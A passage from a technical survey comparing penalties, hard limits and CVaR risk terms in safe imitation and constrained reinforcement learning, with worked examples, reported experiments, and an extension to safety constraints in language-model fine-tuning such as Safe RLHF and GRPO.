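| Safety Gymnasium (21) | 0.46, safe on 3 | 0.27, safe on 18 | 0.37, safe on 17 |
| Bullet Safety Gym (8) | 0.57, safe on 1 | 0.46, safe on 5 | 0.59, safe on 7 |
| MetaDrive driving (9) | 0.76, safe on 1 | 0.33, safe on 9 | 0.50, safe on 7 |

DexDICE was safe on 31 tasks and the matching method on 32, so DexDICE improved performance but not safety. It had the highest return of any safe method on 19 tasks, including ties. "Safe" here is also much weaker than in the theorem because it allows some cost. The safe demonstrations also only had to stay below a cost threshold, so they may include unsafe steps.

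In tests with controlled data quality, DexDICE performed poorly when it had only two safe demonstrations or when only 5% of the high-performing demonstrations were safe. It can combine the two experts' strengths only where their behaviour overlaps. If the careful courier never used the main road, DexDICE would have to take the detour every time.

For the real-world test, one operator drove a wheeled robot around two obstacles with a joystick, recording ten aggressive runs, ten cautious ones and 94 others. Each method then had ten trials:

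| Method | Reached the goal | Seconds to goal | Time too close to obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning the cautious runs | 8 | 36.0 | 3.8% |
| Matching both experts | 8 | 15.9 | 0.7% |
| DexDICE | 10 | 16.9 | 0% |

The difference between eight and ten successes could easily be luck. If two failures fell at random among 20 trials, both would fall in a given method's ten trials about one time in four. In the first row, cloning only the cautious runs still brought the robot too close to obstacles, probably because of the drift described at the start, which safe demonstrations alone do not prevent.

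### What each method has to be told

None of these methods needs a written safety cost, but each needs something else in its place:

| Method | Task reward | Labels | Expert's actions | Trial runs during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse constrained reinforcement learning | Yes | All demonstrations safe | Yes | Yes |
| SafeQIL | Yes | All demonstrations safe | Yes | Yes |
| Learned barrier functions | No | All demonstrations safe | No | Yes |
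| SafeDICE | No | Some trajectories bad | Yes | No |
| DexDICE | No | Some safe, some high-performing | Yes | No |

*Learning Constraints from Offline Demonstrations via Superior Distribution Correction Estimation* (Quan, Xu and Liu, 2024) presents a method for inverse constrained reinforcement learning that needs no trial runs but still requires the reward.

If the assumed reward is wrong, the learner infers the wrong constraints. Suppose the reward counts only steps and the expert avoids a hill because climbing is tiring. The learner concludes that the hill is forbidden. Missing a real constraint is more dangerous. If the assumed reward already makes a hazardous area unattractive, it fully explains the expert's detour, and the learner infers no constraint. The learner may then enter the area as soon as a new task makes that worthwhile.

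One unsafe act among supposedly safe demonstrations can cancel out a lot of good evidence. Under Scobee and Sastry's formula, a trajectory that crosses a forbidden tile has probability zero, so a single crossing rules out the prohibition even if 1,000 other demonstrations avoid the tile. The neural network version is less sensitive to such errors because it weighs the crossing against the learner's own trajectories. DexDICE can discard some errors, but if unsafe steps make up more than a fraction $\kappa$ of the safe data, its threshold cannot exclude them all. Seo and colleagues report that DexDICE tolerates moderate corruption of the safe demonstrations.

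SafeDICE tolerates good demonstrations being mislabelled as bad fairly well. If a tenth of the drivers labelled as bad were good, the smallest ratio in the example would rise from 0.5 to 0.56, and the subtraction would still give the good drivers' exact frequencies. This tolerance is useful because most of a crash recording shows ordinary driving.

Omitting a type of harm from the labels is much worse. Suppose some of the unlabelled drivers also run red lights, but none of the labelled ones do. SafeDICE then subtracts nothing for red-light running, and rescaling by $1/(1-\hat\alpha)$ increases its share. With $\hat\alpha=0.5$, red-light running is twice as common in the target distribution as in the unlabelled data.

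## When penalties, limits and risk terms give the same policy

Penalties, limits and risk terms all trade resemblance to the expert against safety. Let $m(\pi)$ be the mismatch between the policy and the expert, such as GAIL's divergence between occupancy measures, and let $C$ be the total safety cost of a run. The objectives are then:

| Approach | Quantity to minimise | The designer chooses |
|---|---|---|
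| Penalty | $m(\pi)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[C]$ | the weight $\lambda$ |
| Limit | $m(\pi)$, subject to $\mathbb{E}_\pi[C]\le b$ | the limit $b$ |
| Risk term | $m(\pi)+\lambda\,\mathrm{CVaR}_q(C)$ | the weight $\lambda$ and the fraction $q$ |

Every row uses the same safety cost, so any difference between the resulting policies comes from the form of the objective. Penalties and limits both depend on the average cost, so they often lead to the same policy. A risk term can lead to a different policy because it depends on the worst runs. *RAIL* applies its risk term to the discriminator's cost rather than to the safety cost.

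### A rare crash or a certain delay

Suppose a car can take a gap in traffic, as the expert does, or wait. Taking the gap has a mismatch of 0 and a 0.02 probability of causing a crash, which has a cost of 100. Waiting has a mismatch of 1 and always has a cost of 3.

| | Mismatch | Mean cost | CVaR, worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the gap | 0 | 2 | 40 |
| Wait | 1 | 3 | 3 |

With a penalty on the mean cost, taking the gap scores $2\lambda$ and waiting scores $1+3\lambda$, so taking the gap is better for every weight $\lambda$. A limit on the mean cost doesn't favor waiting either, because any limit that waiting satisfies also permits taking the gap. With a risk term, taking the gap scores $40\lambda$ and waiting scores $1+3\lambda$, so waiting is better once $\lambda$ exceeds $1/37$, about 0.027.

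The designer could also get the car to wait by inflating the cost of a crash. If a crash counted as 1,000 instead of 100, the mean cost of the gap would be 20, and any weight above $1/17$ would make waiting best. The collision penalties of 1,000 and 2,000 in reward-augmented imitation learning may work partly this way. The designer then has to choose the inflated cost instead of a tail fraction.

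RAIL itself would take the gap, because the expert does.

### A limit that requires a mixture

In another problem, copying the expert has a cost of 4, while departing from the expert's behaviour has a cost of 0 but a mismatch of 1. The limit on expected cost is 1. If the learner departs in a fraction $x$ of runs, its expected cost is $4(1-x)$, so it must depart in at least 75% of runs. Departing more often would add mismatch, so 75% is best.

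Whether a penalty can produce this policy depends on how mismatch grows with $x$. If it is simply $x$, the penalised objective is

$$x+4\lambda(1-x)=4\lambda+(1-4\lambda)x.$$

This is linear in $x$, so the learner never departs if $\lambda$ is below 0.25 and always departs if $\lambda$ is above it. At exactly 0.25, every value of $x$ is equally good, so no fixed penalty makes 75% the only best choice.

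If the mismatch is $x^2$, the objective is a curve with its minimum at $x=2\lambda$, as long as $\lambda$ is at most 0.5. A weight of 0.375 then gives exactly 75%. GAIL's divergence also curves, and the right weight for it is about 0.40:

| Weight | Departs, mismatch $x$ | Departs, mismatch $x^2$ | Departs, GAIL's divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| 0.25 | any share | 50% | 42% |
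| 0.375 | 100% | 75% | 71% |
| 0.4 | 100% | 80% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 84% |

### Why a weight can replace a limit

Lagrangian duality is the general theory relating penalties to limits. For any weight $\lambda \ge 0$, let $g(\lambda)$ be the lowest value of $m(\pi)+\lambda(\mathbb{E}_\pi[C]-b)$ over all policies. The second term is zero or negative for any policy within the limit, so $g(\lambda)$ cannot exceed the mismatch of the best permitted policy. The difference between that mismatch and the largest value of $g$ is the *duality gap*. If the gap is zero and some weight attains the largest value, the best permitted policy is also among the best policies for that weight.

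Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) prove in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that the duality gap is zero for reinforcement learning with limits on expected totals, provided that rewards are bounded and some policy stays strictly within every limit. The result is surprising because these problems are not convex in the policy, and non-convex problems often have a duality gap.

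The proof averages the occupancy measures of the best policies for two different limits. This average is the occupancy measure of a third policy, whose expected reward and cost are halfway between those of the first two. The best achievable reward is therefore a concave function of the limit, which is enough to rule out a duality gap.

This argument extends to imitation if the mismatch is convex in the occupancy measure, as GAIL's divergence is, because the third policy's mismatch is then at most the average of the other two. *Stochastic convex optimization for provably efficient apprenticeship learning* (2022) uses the same change of variables to make a related imitation problem convex.

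GAIL's divergence also prevents the tie that occurs when the mismatch is $x$, because it is strictly convex in the frequency of every state-action pair the expert visits. If two policies were equally good for some weight but visited those pairs at different rates, averaging their occupancy measures would give a better policy. All the best policies for a weight therefore have the same mismatch, and hence the same expected cost. At the right weight, they all satisfy the limit. This assumes an ideal discriminator and policies that can represent any occupancy measure.

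With neural networks, the equivalence is approximate. Paternain and colleagues show that if a network can reproduce any policy's action probabilities to within $\epsilon$ in each state, it can reproduce that policy's occupancy measure to within $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, or $100\epsilon$ for $\gamma=0.99$. The bound applies to the closest approximation the network can represent, which training may not find.

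A penalty can thus often reproduce a limit in imitation learning, but only once the right weight is known, and that weight depends on the environment. With the limit on expected cost fixed at 1 and a mismatch of $x^2$, raising the cost of copying the expert from 4 to 8 lowers the right weight from 0.375 to about 0.22, and a learner with the old weight always departs. If the cost of copying is 2, the right weight is 0.5, and a learner with the old weight departs in only 37.5% of runs, which gives an expected cost of 1.25, above the limit.

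### When the right weight leaves a tie

Ties are much harder to avoid when the objective is an ordinary reward instead of a mismatch. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with a central location and two sites to monitor. From the centre, the agent must move to one of the sites. From a site, it can stay or return. It must spend at least a third of its time at each site and as much of the remaining time as possible at the centre. Choosing between the two available moves with equal probability at each location is optimal, because the agent then spends a third of its time in each place.

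Suppose the two requirements are replaced with rewards of 1 for each step at the centre and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ for each step at the respective sites. If both weights are below 1, the agent should return to the centre after every visit to a site, so it spends half its time at the centre. If either weight is above 1, the agent should stay forever at the site with the higher weight. If both equal 1, every policy earns the same. No choice of weights makes the policy that satisfies the requirements the only optimal one.

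The duality gap is still zero here. With both weights equal to 1, every policy is optimal, including the right one. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues expect such ties to be widespread. An ordinary decision problem always has a deterministic optimal policy, but one with limits often requires random choices. When only a randomised policy solves the problem with limits, a deterministic policy must tie with it at the right weight.

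Adjusting the weights (multipliers) during training doesn't remove the tie. In their tests, the policy kept switching between leaving a site immediately and never leaving it. Its average behaviour over time satisfied the requirements, but the policy from any single iteration did not. They instead train a policy that takes the current multipliers as inputs, and keep updating the multipliers while the agent is in use. The multipliers record how far the agent has fallen behind on the requirements, and the agent meets them in the long run with probability 1. For a safety cost, however, a long-run average could still permit a dangerous period followed by a very cautious one.

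GAIL avoids this problem because its imitation cost is not a fixed reward. In the example with a limit of 1, the discriminator's cost for copying the expert is $\log 0.2\approx-1.61$ at the solution, and the penalty is $0.40\times4\approx1.61$. These cancel, so copying and departing both have a total cost of zero. If the discriminator were then held fixed, every policy would have the same total cost. The share of departures stays at 75% only because the discriminator changes whenever that share does.

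### When no weight works

In some problems, no penalty weight makes the best permitted policy optimal, even as a tie. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, illustrate this with the problem of minimising $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$, subject to $\sin x\le0.5$. The solution is $x=\pi/6$, but the penalised objective $\cos x+c\sin x$ is always lowest at one end of the range. For $c<1$ the minimum is at $\pi/2$, where $\sin x=1$ breaks the limit. For $c>1$ it is at 0, which satisfies the limit but gives $\cos x$ its largest value.

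The same can happen when the policy must be deterministic, or when the network is too small to represent mixtures of behaviours, because the averaging step in the zero-gap proof then fails. An adjustable multiplier can still work. Ramirez and colleagues reached the solution for all eight limits they tested between 0.1 and 0.8, but only after damping the multiplier's updates. They note that this damping is equivalent to the augmented Lagrangian method, which changes the shape of the objective by adding a squared penalty on the violation.

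A limit on CVaR can also have no equivalent weight. Suppose the car at the gap in traffic must keep its CVaR for the worst 5% of trips at or below 10, and its mismatch is the fraction of trips on which it waits. The best policy takes the gap on about 18% of trips, but no weight on the CVaR produces this policy. The mixture has a CVaR of 10, while the average of the two options' separate CVaRs, weighted by how often the car chooses each, is 9.7. For any weight, either always taking the gap or always waiting therefore scores better than mixing.

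Uncertainty about the environment has a similar effect. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) considers policies that must meet a limit under the worst transition probabilities in some range. In its example, the duality gap is positive whenever the range contains more than one value. This is plausible because a policy no longer has a single occupancy measure.

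### Penalising only the excess

A designer who knows the limit can use a penalty that requires much less tuning, by penalising only the amount by which the expected cost exceeds the limit:

$$m(\pi)+\kappa\max\big(0,\;\mathbb{E}_\pi[C]-b\big).$$

In the example with a limit of 1 and a mismatch of $x$, any penalty weight $\kappa$ above 0.25 makes the learner depart in exactly 75% of runs. Departing more often reduces the penalty by more than it adds mismatch until the rate reaches 75%, where the penalty is zero. *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) proves that in convex problems a penalty of this kind enforces the limit exactly for any weight above the Lagrange multiplier, and *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a similar theorem. Aboudonia and Hovakimyan use such a penalty to enforce their CVaR constraint.

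Squaring the excess removes this advantage. With a penalty of $\kappa(\mathbb{E}_\pi[C]-b)^2$ above the limit, the best policy in the example exceeds the limit by $1/(8\kappa)$, which is positive for every finite $\kappa$. *CSPO* (2026) notes that smooth penalties like this one typically require an infinite weight to match a limit exactly, and that large weights can make gradients noisy and policies too cautious.

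Penalising the excess cost of each run, instead of the excess of the average, leads to a different kind of limit. Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, add the running total of the cost to the state, so that the penalty can depend on it. They prove two equivalences for reinforcement learning with a known reward:

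- A penalty proportional to a run's excess over a threshold gives a policy that is also optimal under some limit on the expected excess.
- A fixed fine for every run that passes the threshold gives a policy that is also optimal under some limit on the probability of doing so.

As the penalty grows, both limits shrink towards zero, which leaves only policies that never pass the threshold.

Either penalty can make the car wait for a safer moment. With a threshold of 3, waiting has no excess cost, while taking the gap has an expected excess of $0.02\times97=1.94$. Waiting is best if the weight on the excess is above about 0.52, or if the fine is above 50. So a penalty can have the same effect as a risk term if it applies to the total cost of a run.

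These theorems show that a matching limit exists for a given weight, but they do not provide a weight for every limit. The example with a mismatch of $x$ again shows why. If at most 25% of runs may have a cost above 1, the learner must depart in 75% of runs, and no fine makes 75% the only optimal share.

Jiang and colleagues call their limit on the expected excess a CVaR constraint, but it is not exactly one. By the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, if the expected excess over a threshold $c$ is at most $\beta$, the CVaR for the worst fraction $q$ is at most $c+\beta/q$. For the gap in traffic, this bound is 41.8, slightly above the true CVaR of 40.

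The running total matters because a reward that depends only on the current state and action can't express most risk-sensitive or multi-objective tasks. Skalse and Abate (2024) show this in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* and derive the exact conditions under which such a reward can express them. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) needs no running total because it limits the CVaR of a quantity such as speed over individual steps, and this limit becomes a modified reward for each step. The method limits the worst steps, not the worst runs, so it treats ten dangerous seconds in one trip the same as one dangerous second in each of ten trips.

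### Fixed weights against limits in experiments

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) reports an early test of fixed penalty weights. Simulated robots earned rewards for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower safe area. The paper's algorithm computes a new multiplier for every policy update, so that the update should keep the safety cost within the limit. Achiam, Held and colleagues compared this algorithm with fixed weights of 1, 5 and 50. On a four-legged robot, a weight of 1 led to very high safety costs, while with a weight of 5 the robot never learned to earn any reward. The straight-line example predicts such an abrupt change, although training that got stuck could also explain it.

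Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, compared fixed and adjustable weights on six simulated robots that had to keep their average motor torque below 25%. The table shows torque, then reward:

| Robot | No penalty | Weight 0.1 | Weight 100 | Adjustable weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 30.4%, 94 | 32.8%, 17 | 2.4%, 12 | 24.0%, 73 |
| Walker | 24.6%, 3,364 | 13.6%, 824 | 17.8%, 266 | 25.2%, 592 |
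| Hopper | 31.5%, 2,611 | 15.7%, 866 | 14.3%, 329 | 26.0%, 1,139 |
| Humanoid | 28.6%, 617 | 28.5%, 1,152 | 30.5%, 119 | 24.3%, 606 |
| HalfCheetah | 37.8%, 2,990 | 13.9%, −0.4 | 13.9%, −2.4 | 26.7%, 1,547 |
| Ant | 36.7%, 1,313 | 16.6%, 1,012 | 16.7%, 957 | 15.2%, 1,032 |

A fixed penalty weight of 0.1 worked well on Ant, left Swimmer and Humanoid above the limit, and stopped HalfCheetah from earning any reward. Results with the adjustable weight were more consistent, but three robots still slightly exceeded the limit. On Walker, training with no penalty satisfied the limit and earned more than five times as much reward as training with the adjustable weight. Duality can't explain that result, so training must have gone wrong.

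*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also found that usable penalty weights vary widely between tasks. The largest weight that preserved at least 75% of the unpenalised return was 1 in a simple grid task, 10 in two other tasks and 30 in two more.

Ramirez and colleagues measured the tuning burden on a classification task in which the average predicted probability of one class had to be at least 70%. They tried the same 20 values, spanning six orders of magnitude, first as penalty weights and then as learning rates for a multiplier. None of the weights brought the average within one percentage point of the target, but 15 of the learning rates did. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a suitable weight. In another task, finding a good weight took seven full training runs. They don't object to penalties for soft preferences, or to penalties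 on the excess over a limit. They point out that a model can satisfy a limit in training and break it on new data.

There is less evidence from imitation learning. *OSIL* reports that an adjustable weight consistently gave lower costs than a fixed one, although the results were sensitive to a setting that controls the adjustment. Shao and colleagues' main comparison does not include a fixed penalty.

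No published experiment seems to compare a penalty, a limit and a risk term on the same imitation task. Geiger and Straehle compared driving penalties with a safety layer, but did not include a risk term. In reinforcement learning, *Imitate the Good and Avoid the Bad* (2023) compares limits on the mean cost with limits on CVaR. In both of its test environments, the same basic algorithm had lower costs and better performance with the CVaR limit. However, the paper's own method estimates the CVaR for the worst half of runs as the mean plus 0.8 standard deviations, which is correct only for normally distributed costs. For the gap in traffic, this would give about 13 instead of the true value of 4.

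### Interleaved projection

Cao and Borrelli alternate between imitation steps and safety steps instead of adding the two objectives together. Their method needs a safety filter, a program that finds the safe action closest to any proposed one. An ordinary imitation step moves the network's actions towards the expert's. A block of safety steps then moves them towards the filter's corrected versions. The filter recomputes these corrections before every safety step. After training, the network drives without the filter.

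Suppose the expert's action is 1.5 but only actions up to 1 are safe. With squared imitation loss and a squared penalty of weight $\lambda$ on the distance from the safe set, the best action is $(1.5+\lambda)/(1+\lambda)$. This is 1.25 for $\lambda=1$, about 1.05 for $\lambda=10$ and about 1.005 for $\lambda=100$, so it is always slightly unsafe. The alternating method instead moves the action a little towards 1.5 and then back towards 1. With enough safety steps in each block, it can get as close to 1 as desired.

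The main test was a simulated race on an L-shaped track. The learner used DAgger, so an expert controller labelled the states that the learner reached. The filter tried 57 actions near the proposed one and accepted an action only if the car could then brake and steer back to the centreline without leaving the track. Cao and Borrelli tested each trained policy from 120 starting positions and counted an episode as a violation if the car left the track or turned more than 90 degrees away from the track's direction.

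| Driver or training method | Episodes with a violation | Lap time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 25.8% | 5.171 |
| Expert with the filter while driving | 0% | 5.219 |
| Plain imitation | 15.3% | 5.144 |
| Imitation of the filtered expert | 6.7% | 5.189 |
| Penalty, best weight (0.1) | 5.8% | 5.136 |
| Penalty, weight 10 | 20.7% | 5.209 |
| Adjustable penalty, better of two settings | 12.8% | 5.178 |
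| Interleaved projection, weight 10 | 1.0% | 5.139 |

Interleaved projection had about a sixth as many violations as the best fixed penalty, with almost the same lap time. Its weight, which sets the size of the safety steps, only has to be large enough. At weights of 1 or less, the method had violations in 8% to 16% of episodes. By contrast, raising the penalty's weight from 0.1 to 10 made the car both slower and less safe. The adjustable penalty did worse than the best fixed one, so finding the weight automatically was not enough here.

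Extra computation explains only part of the gain. When the penalty method also used several safety updates per batch, its violation rate at a weight of 10 fell from 20.7% to 5.7%. Refreshing the corrections mattered too, as interleaved projection had violations in 6.1% of episodes when the filter computed them only once per block. The different optimisers used for the two methods' safety updates may also have contributed.

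Cao and Borrelli prove that interleaved projection brings the network's actions on the training states into the safe set if every safety step moves them mostly in the right direction. If the blocks of safety steps also grow longer, the remaining violation shrinks to zero. They also bound the distance to the best safe policy, under the further condition that the imitation and safety steps together are accurate enough.

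The racing policy did not meet that further condition. The network uses the same weights for every state, so correcting the action in one state also changes the actions in others. The filter corrected 6% to 7.5% of the states in the safety steps, and 88% to 95% of the resulting change (measured as squared differences) occurred in states that needed no correction. The theory also assumes a fixed dataset and a convex set of safe actions, but the racing task had neither.

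In a simpler control problem that suits the theory better, about 70% of the training states needed correction. With interleaved projection, the policy left the permitted region in at most 1% of episodes. Penalties with weights of 300 and 1,000 did almost as well, at 2% and 1%. Interleaved projection therefore had a much larger advantage in the earlier task, which its theory does not cover.

The racing gain seems to come from the training data. The safety steps changed how the car drove early in training, which changed which states the expert labelled. To test this explanation, Cao and Borrelli used plain imitation to train a new network on the final dataset from a version with seven safety steps per block. This network had violations in 3.6% of episodes, close to the 2.5% for the policies trained with that version. A network trained on the dataset from a plain imitation run had violations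 in 31%. Cao and Borrelli did not repeat the test with data from the penalty runs, so it is unclear whether penalties did worse because they led to worse data. If the data does explain the gain, interleaved projection may help much less when the learner has only a fixed set of recordings.

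## The same formulations in language model training

A language model is also a policy. Its state is the text so far, and its action is the next token (a word or part of a word). Developers first train it to predict human-written text, which is behavioural cloning on a huge scale. They then usually train it to imitate a smaller set of good replies to users' requests, or *prompts*. The text used in the first stage includes insults and dangerous advice, so the model can still produce harmful replies, and developers use penalties, limits and risk terms to make these rarer.

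### A penalty for drifting from the imitation model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of replies, and a separate network, the reward model, learns to score the preferred ones higher. Let $r(x,y)$ be its score for reply $y$ to prompt $x$, and let $\pi_0$ be the model that imitation produced. Fine-tuning then solves

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_\pi[r(x,y)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

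This is reward augmentation, with the same KL penalty that some driving systems use to stay close to the imitation policy, and $\beta$ is again its weight. As *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) shows, the solution also has the same form, with a whole reply in place of a single action:

$$\pi(y|x)=\frac{\pi_0(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}.$$

The constant $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) derives the same result for rewards that a program can check, such as whether an answer is correct.

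Suppose $\pi_0$ gives a harmful reply with probability 1%, the reward is −5 for this reply and 0 for all others, and $\beta=1$. Multiplying by $e^{-5}$ and renormalising reduces the probability to about 0.007%. Halving $\beta$ reduces it to about 0.00005%. No finite penalty reduces it to zero.

At a rate of 0.007%, a billion such prompts would still produce about 68,000 harmful replies. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) notes that even rare behaviours will occur when there are billions of queries a day. They are also hard to measure, because a tester would need about 15,000 samples to see one harmful reply. The paper's method instead samples from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and reweights the results.

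### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) trains separate models for helpfulness and harm instead of combining both in a single reward model. Annotators give replies one ranking for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, and label a reply safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories. The helpfulness rankings are used to train a reward model, and the harmlessness rankings and safety labels to train a cost model $c(x,y)$, which should be positive for unsafe replies and negative for safe ones.

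Dai and colleagues would ideally require every reply to have a cost $c\le0$. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) explains that this constraint is hard to enforce because it covers every possible reply. Safe RLHF therefore limits only the expected cost and adjusts a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ during training. For a fixed $\lambda$, the best policy multiplies each reply's original probability by $e^{(r-\lambda c)/\beta}$ and renormalises.

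If the harmful reply in the example has a cost of 1, all other replies have a cost of 0, and every reply has the same reward, then limiting harmful replies to 0.1% requires a multiplier of about 2.3. If $\pi_0$ produced the harmful reply 10% of the time instead of 1%, the multiplier would need to be about 4.7, and a fixed weight of 2.3 would leave the rate at 1.1%.

Dai and colleagues applied three rounds of Safe RLHF to Alpaca-7B. From the second round on, they added prompts that researchers had written to provoke harmful replies. Human raters judged 53.08% of the original model's replies harmful, compared with 2.45% after the third round, and found the final model more helpful. Each round used new prompts and new preference data, so these figures reflect the whole procedure and not just the multiplier.

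A separate experiment compared the multiplier with seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. None of the fixed weights did as well on helpfulness and harmlessness together, as judged by GPT-4. In theory, however, one fixed weight should give the same policy as the limit, because the drift penalty makes the problem strictly convex and so prevents ties. Either the right weight lay between those tested, or adjusting the weight during training helped in a way the theory doesn't cover.

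Two later methods rely on this relationship between limits and penalties. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model generates its reply.

### Safe replies that offset harmful ones

In the robot tasks, a harmless step had a cost of zero, but Safe RLHF's cost model gives safe replies negative costs. A very safe reply can therefore offset a harmful one when costs are averaged. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this *safety compensation*. If the replies to two prompts have costs of −10 and 5, the average is −2.5, which satisfies a limit of zero even though the second reply is unsafe.

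They fix this by replacing $c$ with $\max(0,c)$, so that only unsafe replies count. In one test, the starting model's average cost already met the limit, although nearly half of its replies were unsafe. Training with the ordinary limit did not make it safer, but training with the modified cost reduced the number of unsafe replies. Peng and colleagues prove that limiting the modified cost to zero is equivalent to requiring every reply to be safe. But the exponential formula implies that no finite multiplier can achieve this if the original model sometimes gives unsafe replies, so the multiplier would have to keep growing.

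*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) addresses a different weakness. A model can meet the limit on its training prompts by luck, so the method tests each candidate on held-out data and returns only models that pass with high confidence. The guarantee still covers only the expected cost, so it does not rule out safety compensation.

### Constraints with group-relative training

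Many developers now use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several replies to each prompt and scores each one relative to the group's mean and standard deviation. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis and de Schaetzen, 2026) shows that this scoring causes a problem for multipliers. If training combines reward and cost into $r-\lambda c$ before dividing by the standard deviation, raising one multiplier also changes the influence of every other term.

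If reward and cost are uncorrelated and each has a standard deviation of 1, the combined score has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1+\lambda^2}$. Raising $\lambda$ from 3 to 30 then increases the effective weight on cost only from 0.95 to 1.00, but cuts the weight on reward from 0.32 to 0.03. Girgis and de Schaetzen avoid this by normalising the signals before combining them. In a grid task, a driving benchmark and mathematical reasoning, their method satisfied the constraints better without losing task performance.

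*Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) describes another failure, which occurs when all the replies in a group are equally safe or equally harmful. Their relative safety scores are then all zero, so the model learns nothing about safety from them. If 1% of replies are harmful, a group of eight contains a harmful one only about 8% of the time. The paper's method supplies a safe reference reply when the scores are all zero. It also applies the drift penalty only to benign prompts, since on harmful prompts the penalty would preserve the original model's unsafe behavior.

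The multiplier can still oscillate whichever algorithm updates the policy. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) places several Safe RLHF methods in one framework and proves that, in one variant, the final policy converges, not just the average over training.

### Risk-averse fine-tuning

*Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) uses CVaR instead of a limit on the mean. In each iteration, the algorithm generates one reply to each prompt in a batch. It starts by updating the model on all the replies and, over the course of training, gradually narrows the selection to a chosen fraction with the lowest rewards, so that the model also learns from successes early on. Lacotte and colleagues delayed their risk term for a similar reason.

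The main tests used GPT-2, a small model with 117 million parameters. The model had to continue film reviews in a positive tone and continue online texts without toxicity. The table gives average scores on the most negative or toxic prompts, where higher is better:

| Task | Imitation only | RLHF | Risk-averse RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | −2.47 | −1.16 | −0.44 |
| Jigsaw comments | 0.53 | 1.69 | 2.06 |
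| RealToxicityPrompts | 1.15 | 2.56 | 2.83 |

The gains on the two toxicity tasks are large compared with the variation across three training runs. On the film reviews, the standard deviations of 0.37 and 0.51 make the result less certain. The risk-averse version also scored higher on the film reviews in a single run with GPT-J (six billion parameters), at −1.11 against −1.51.

These scores are averages over difficult prompts, so they don't show whether the worst replies to a given prompt improved. A reply can also score high and be incoherent. One prompt described a film as awful and its plot as stupid, then ended mid-sentence with "The acting". The risk-averse model completed the sentence by describing the acting as fantastic.

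### One model for every risk level

*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a single model that takes the tail fraction $q$ as an input, so a user can choose the level of caution after training. For each prompt, the objective is the average score of the worst fraction $q$ of replies. A small network predicts the threshold for each prompt and value of $q$, much as RAIL learns its $\nu$.

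They trained at five risk levels and tested at four levels in between, mainly on a model with 70 million parameters. The table shows CVaR on two of their three tasks for models trained at one fixed level with Chaudhary and colleagues' method, and for the adjustable model. Higher is better:

| Training | Harmlessness, worst 20% | Harmlessness, worst 80% | Film reviews, worst 20% | Film reviews, worst 80% |
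|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Worst 50% | 5.75 | 9.10 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| Worst 90% | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Adjustable | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

The adjustable model did at least as well as each fixed one in all four columns. On harmlessness, the model trained for the worst 10% nearly matched it at both levels, so there was little reason to choose a less cautious setting. Greater helpfulness might have been a reason to do so, but this task scored only harm. On the film reviews, caution seemed to lower the broader average, although the difference is smaller than the standard deviations of about 0.25.

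In theory, the risk level should not matter at all here, because Liu and colleagues put the drift penalty inside the CVaR. They score each reply as

$$r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)}.$$

Under the exponential solution for ordinary RLHF, this score equals $\beta\log Z(x)$ for every reply. In the example with a reward of −5, the harmful reply and every other reply score about −0.01, because the harmful reply's lower probability exactly offsets its lower reward. The worst tenth of replies therefore has the same average score as all replies together. No policy can raise the average of the worst tenth further, because it never exceeds the overall average, which ordinary RLHF already maximises. The ideal policy is therefore the same at every risk level, and the differences in the table must come from training or networks that fall short of the ideal.

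If the CVaR covered only the reward and the drift penalty stayed outside it, the risk level would have a large effect. With $q=0.1$, the harmful reply's reward of −5 would count as −50, and the reply's probability would fall to about $2\times10^{-24}$.

### Limits on the whole cost distribution

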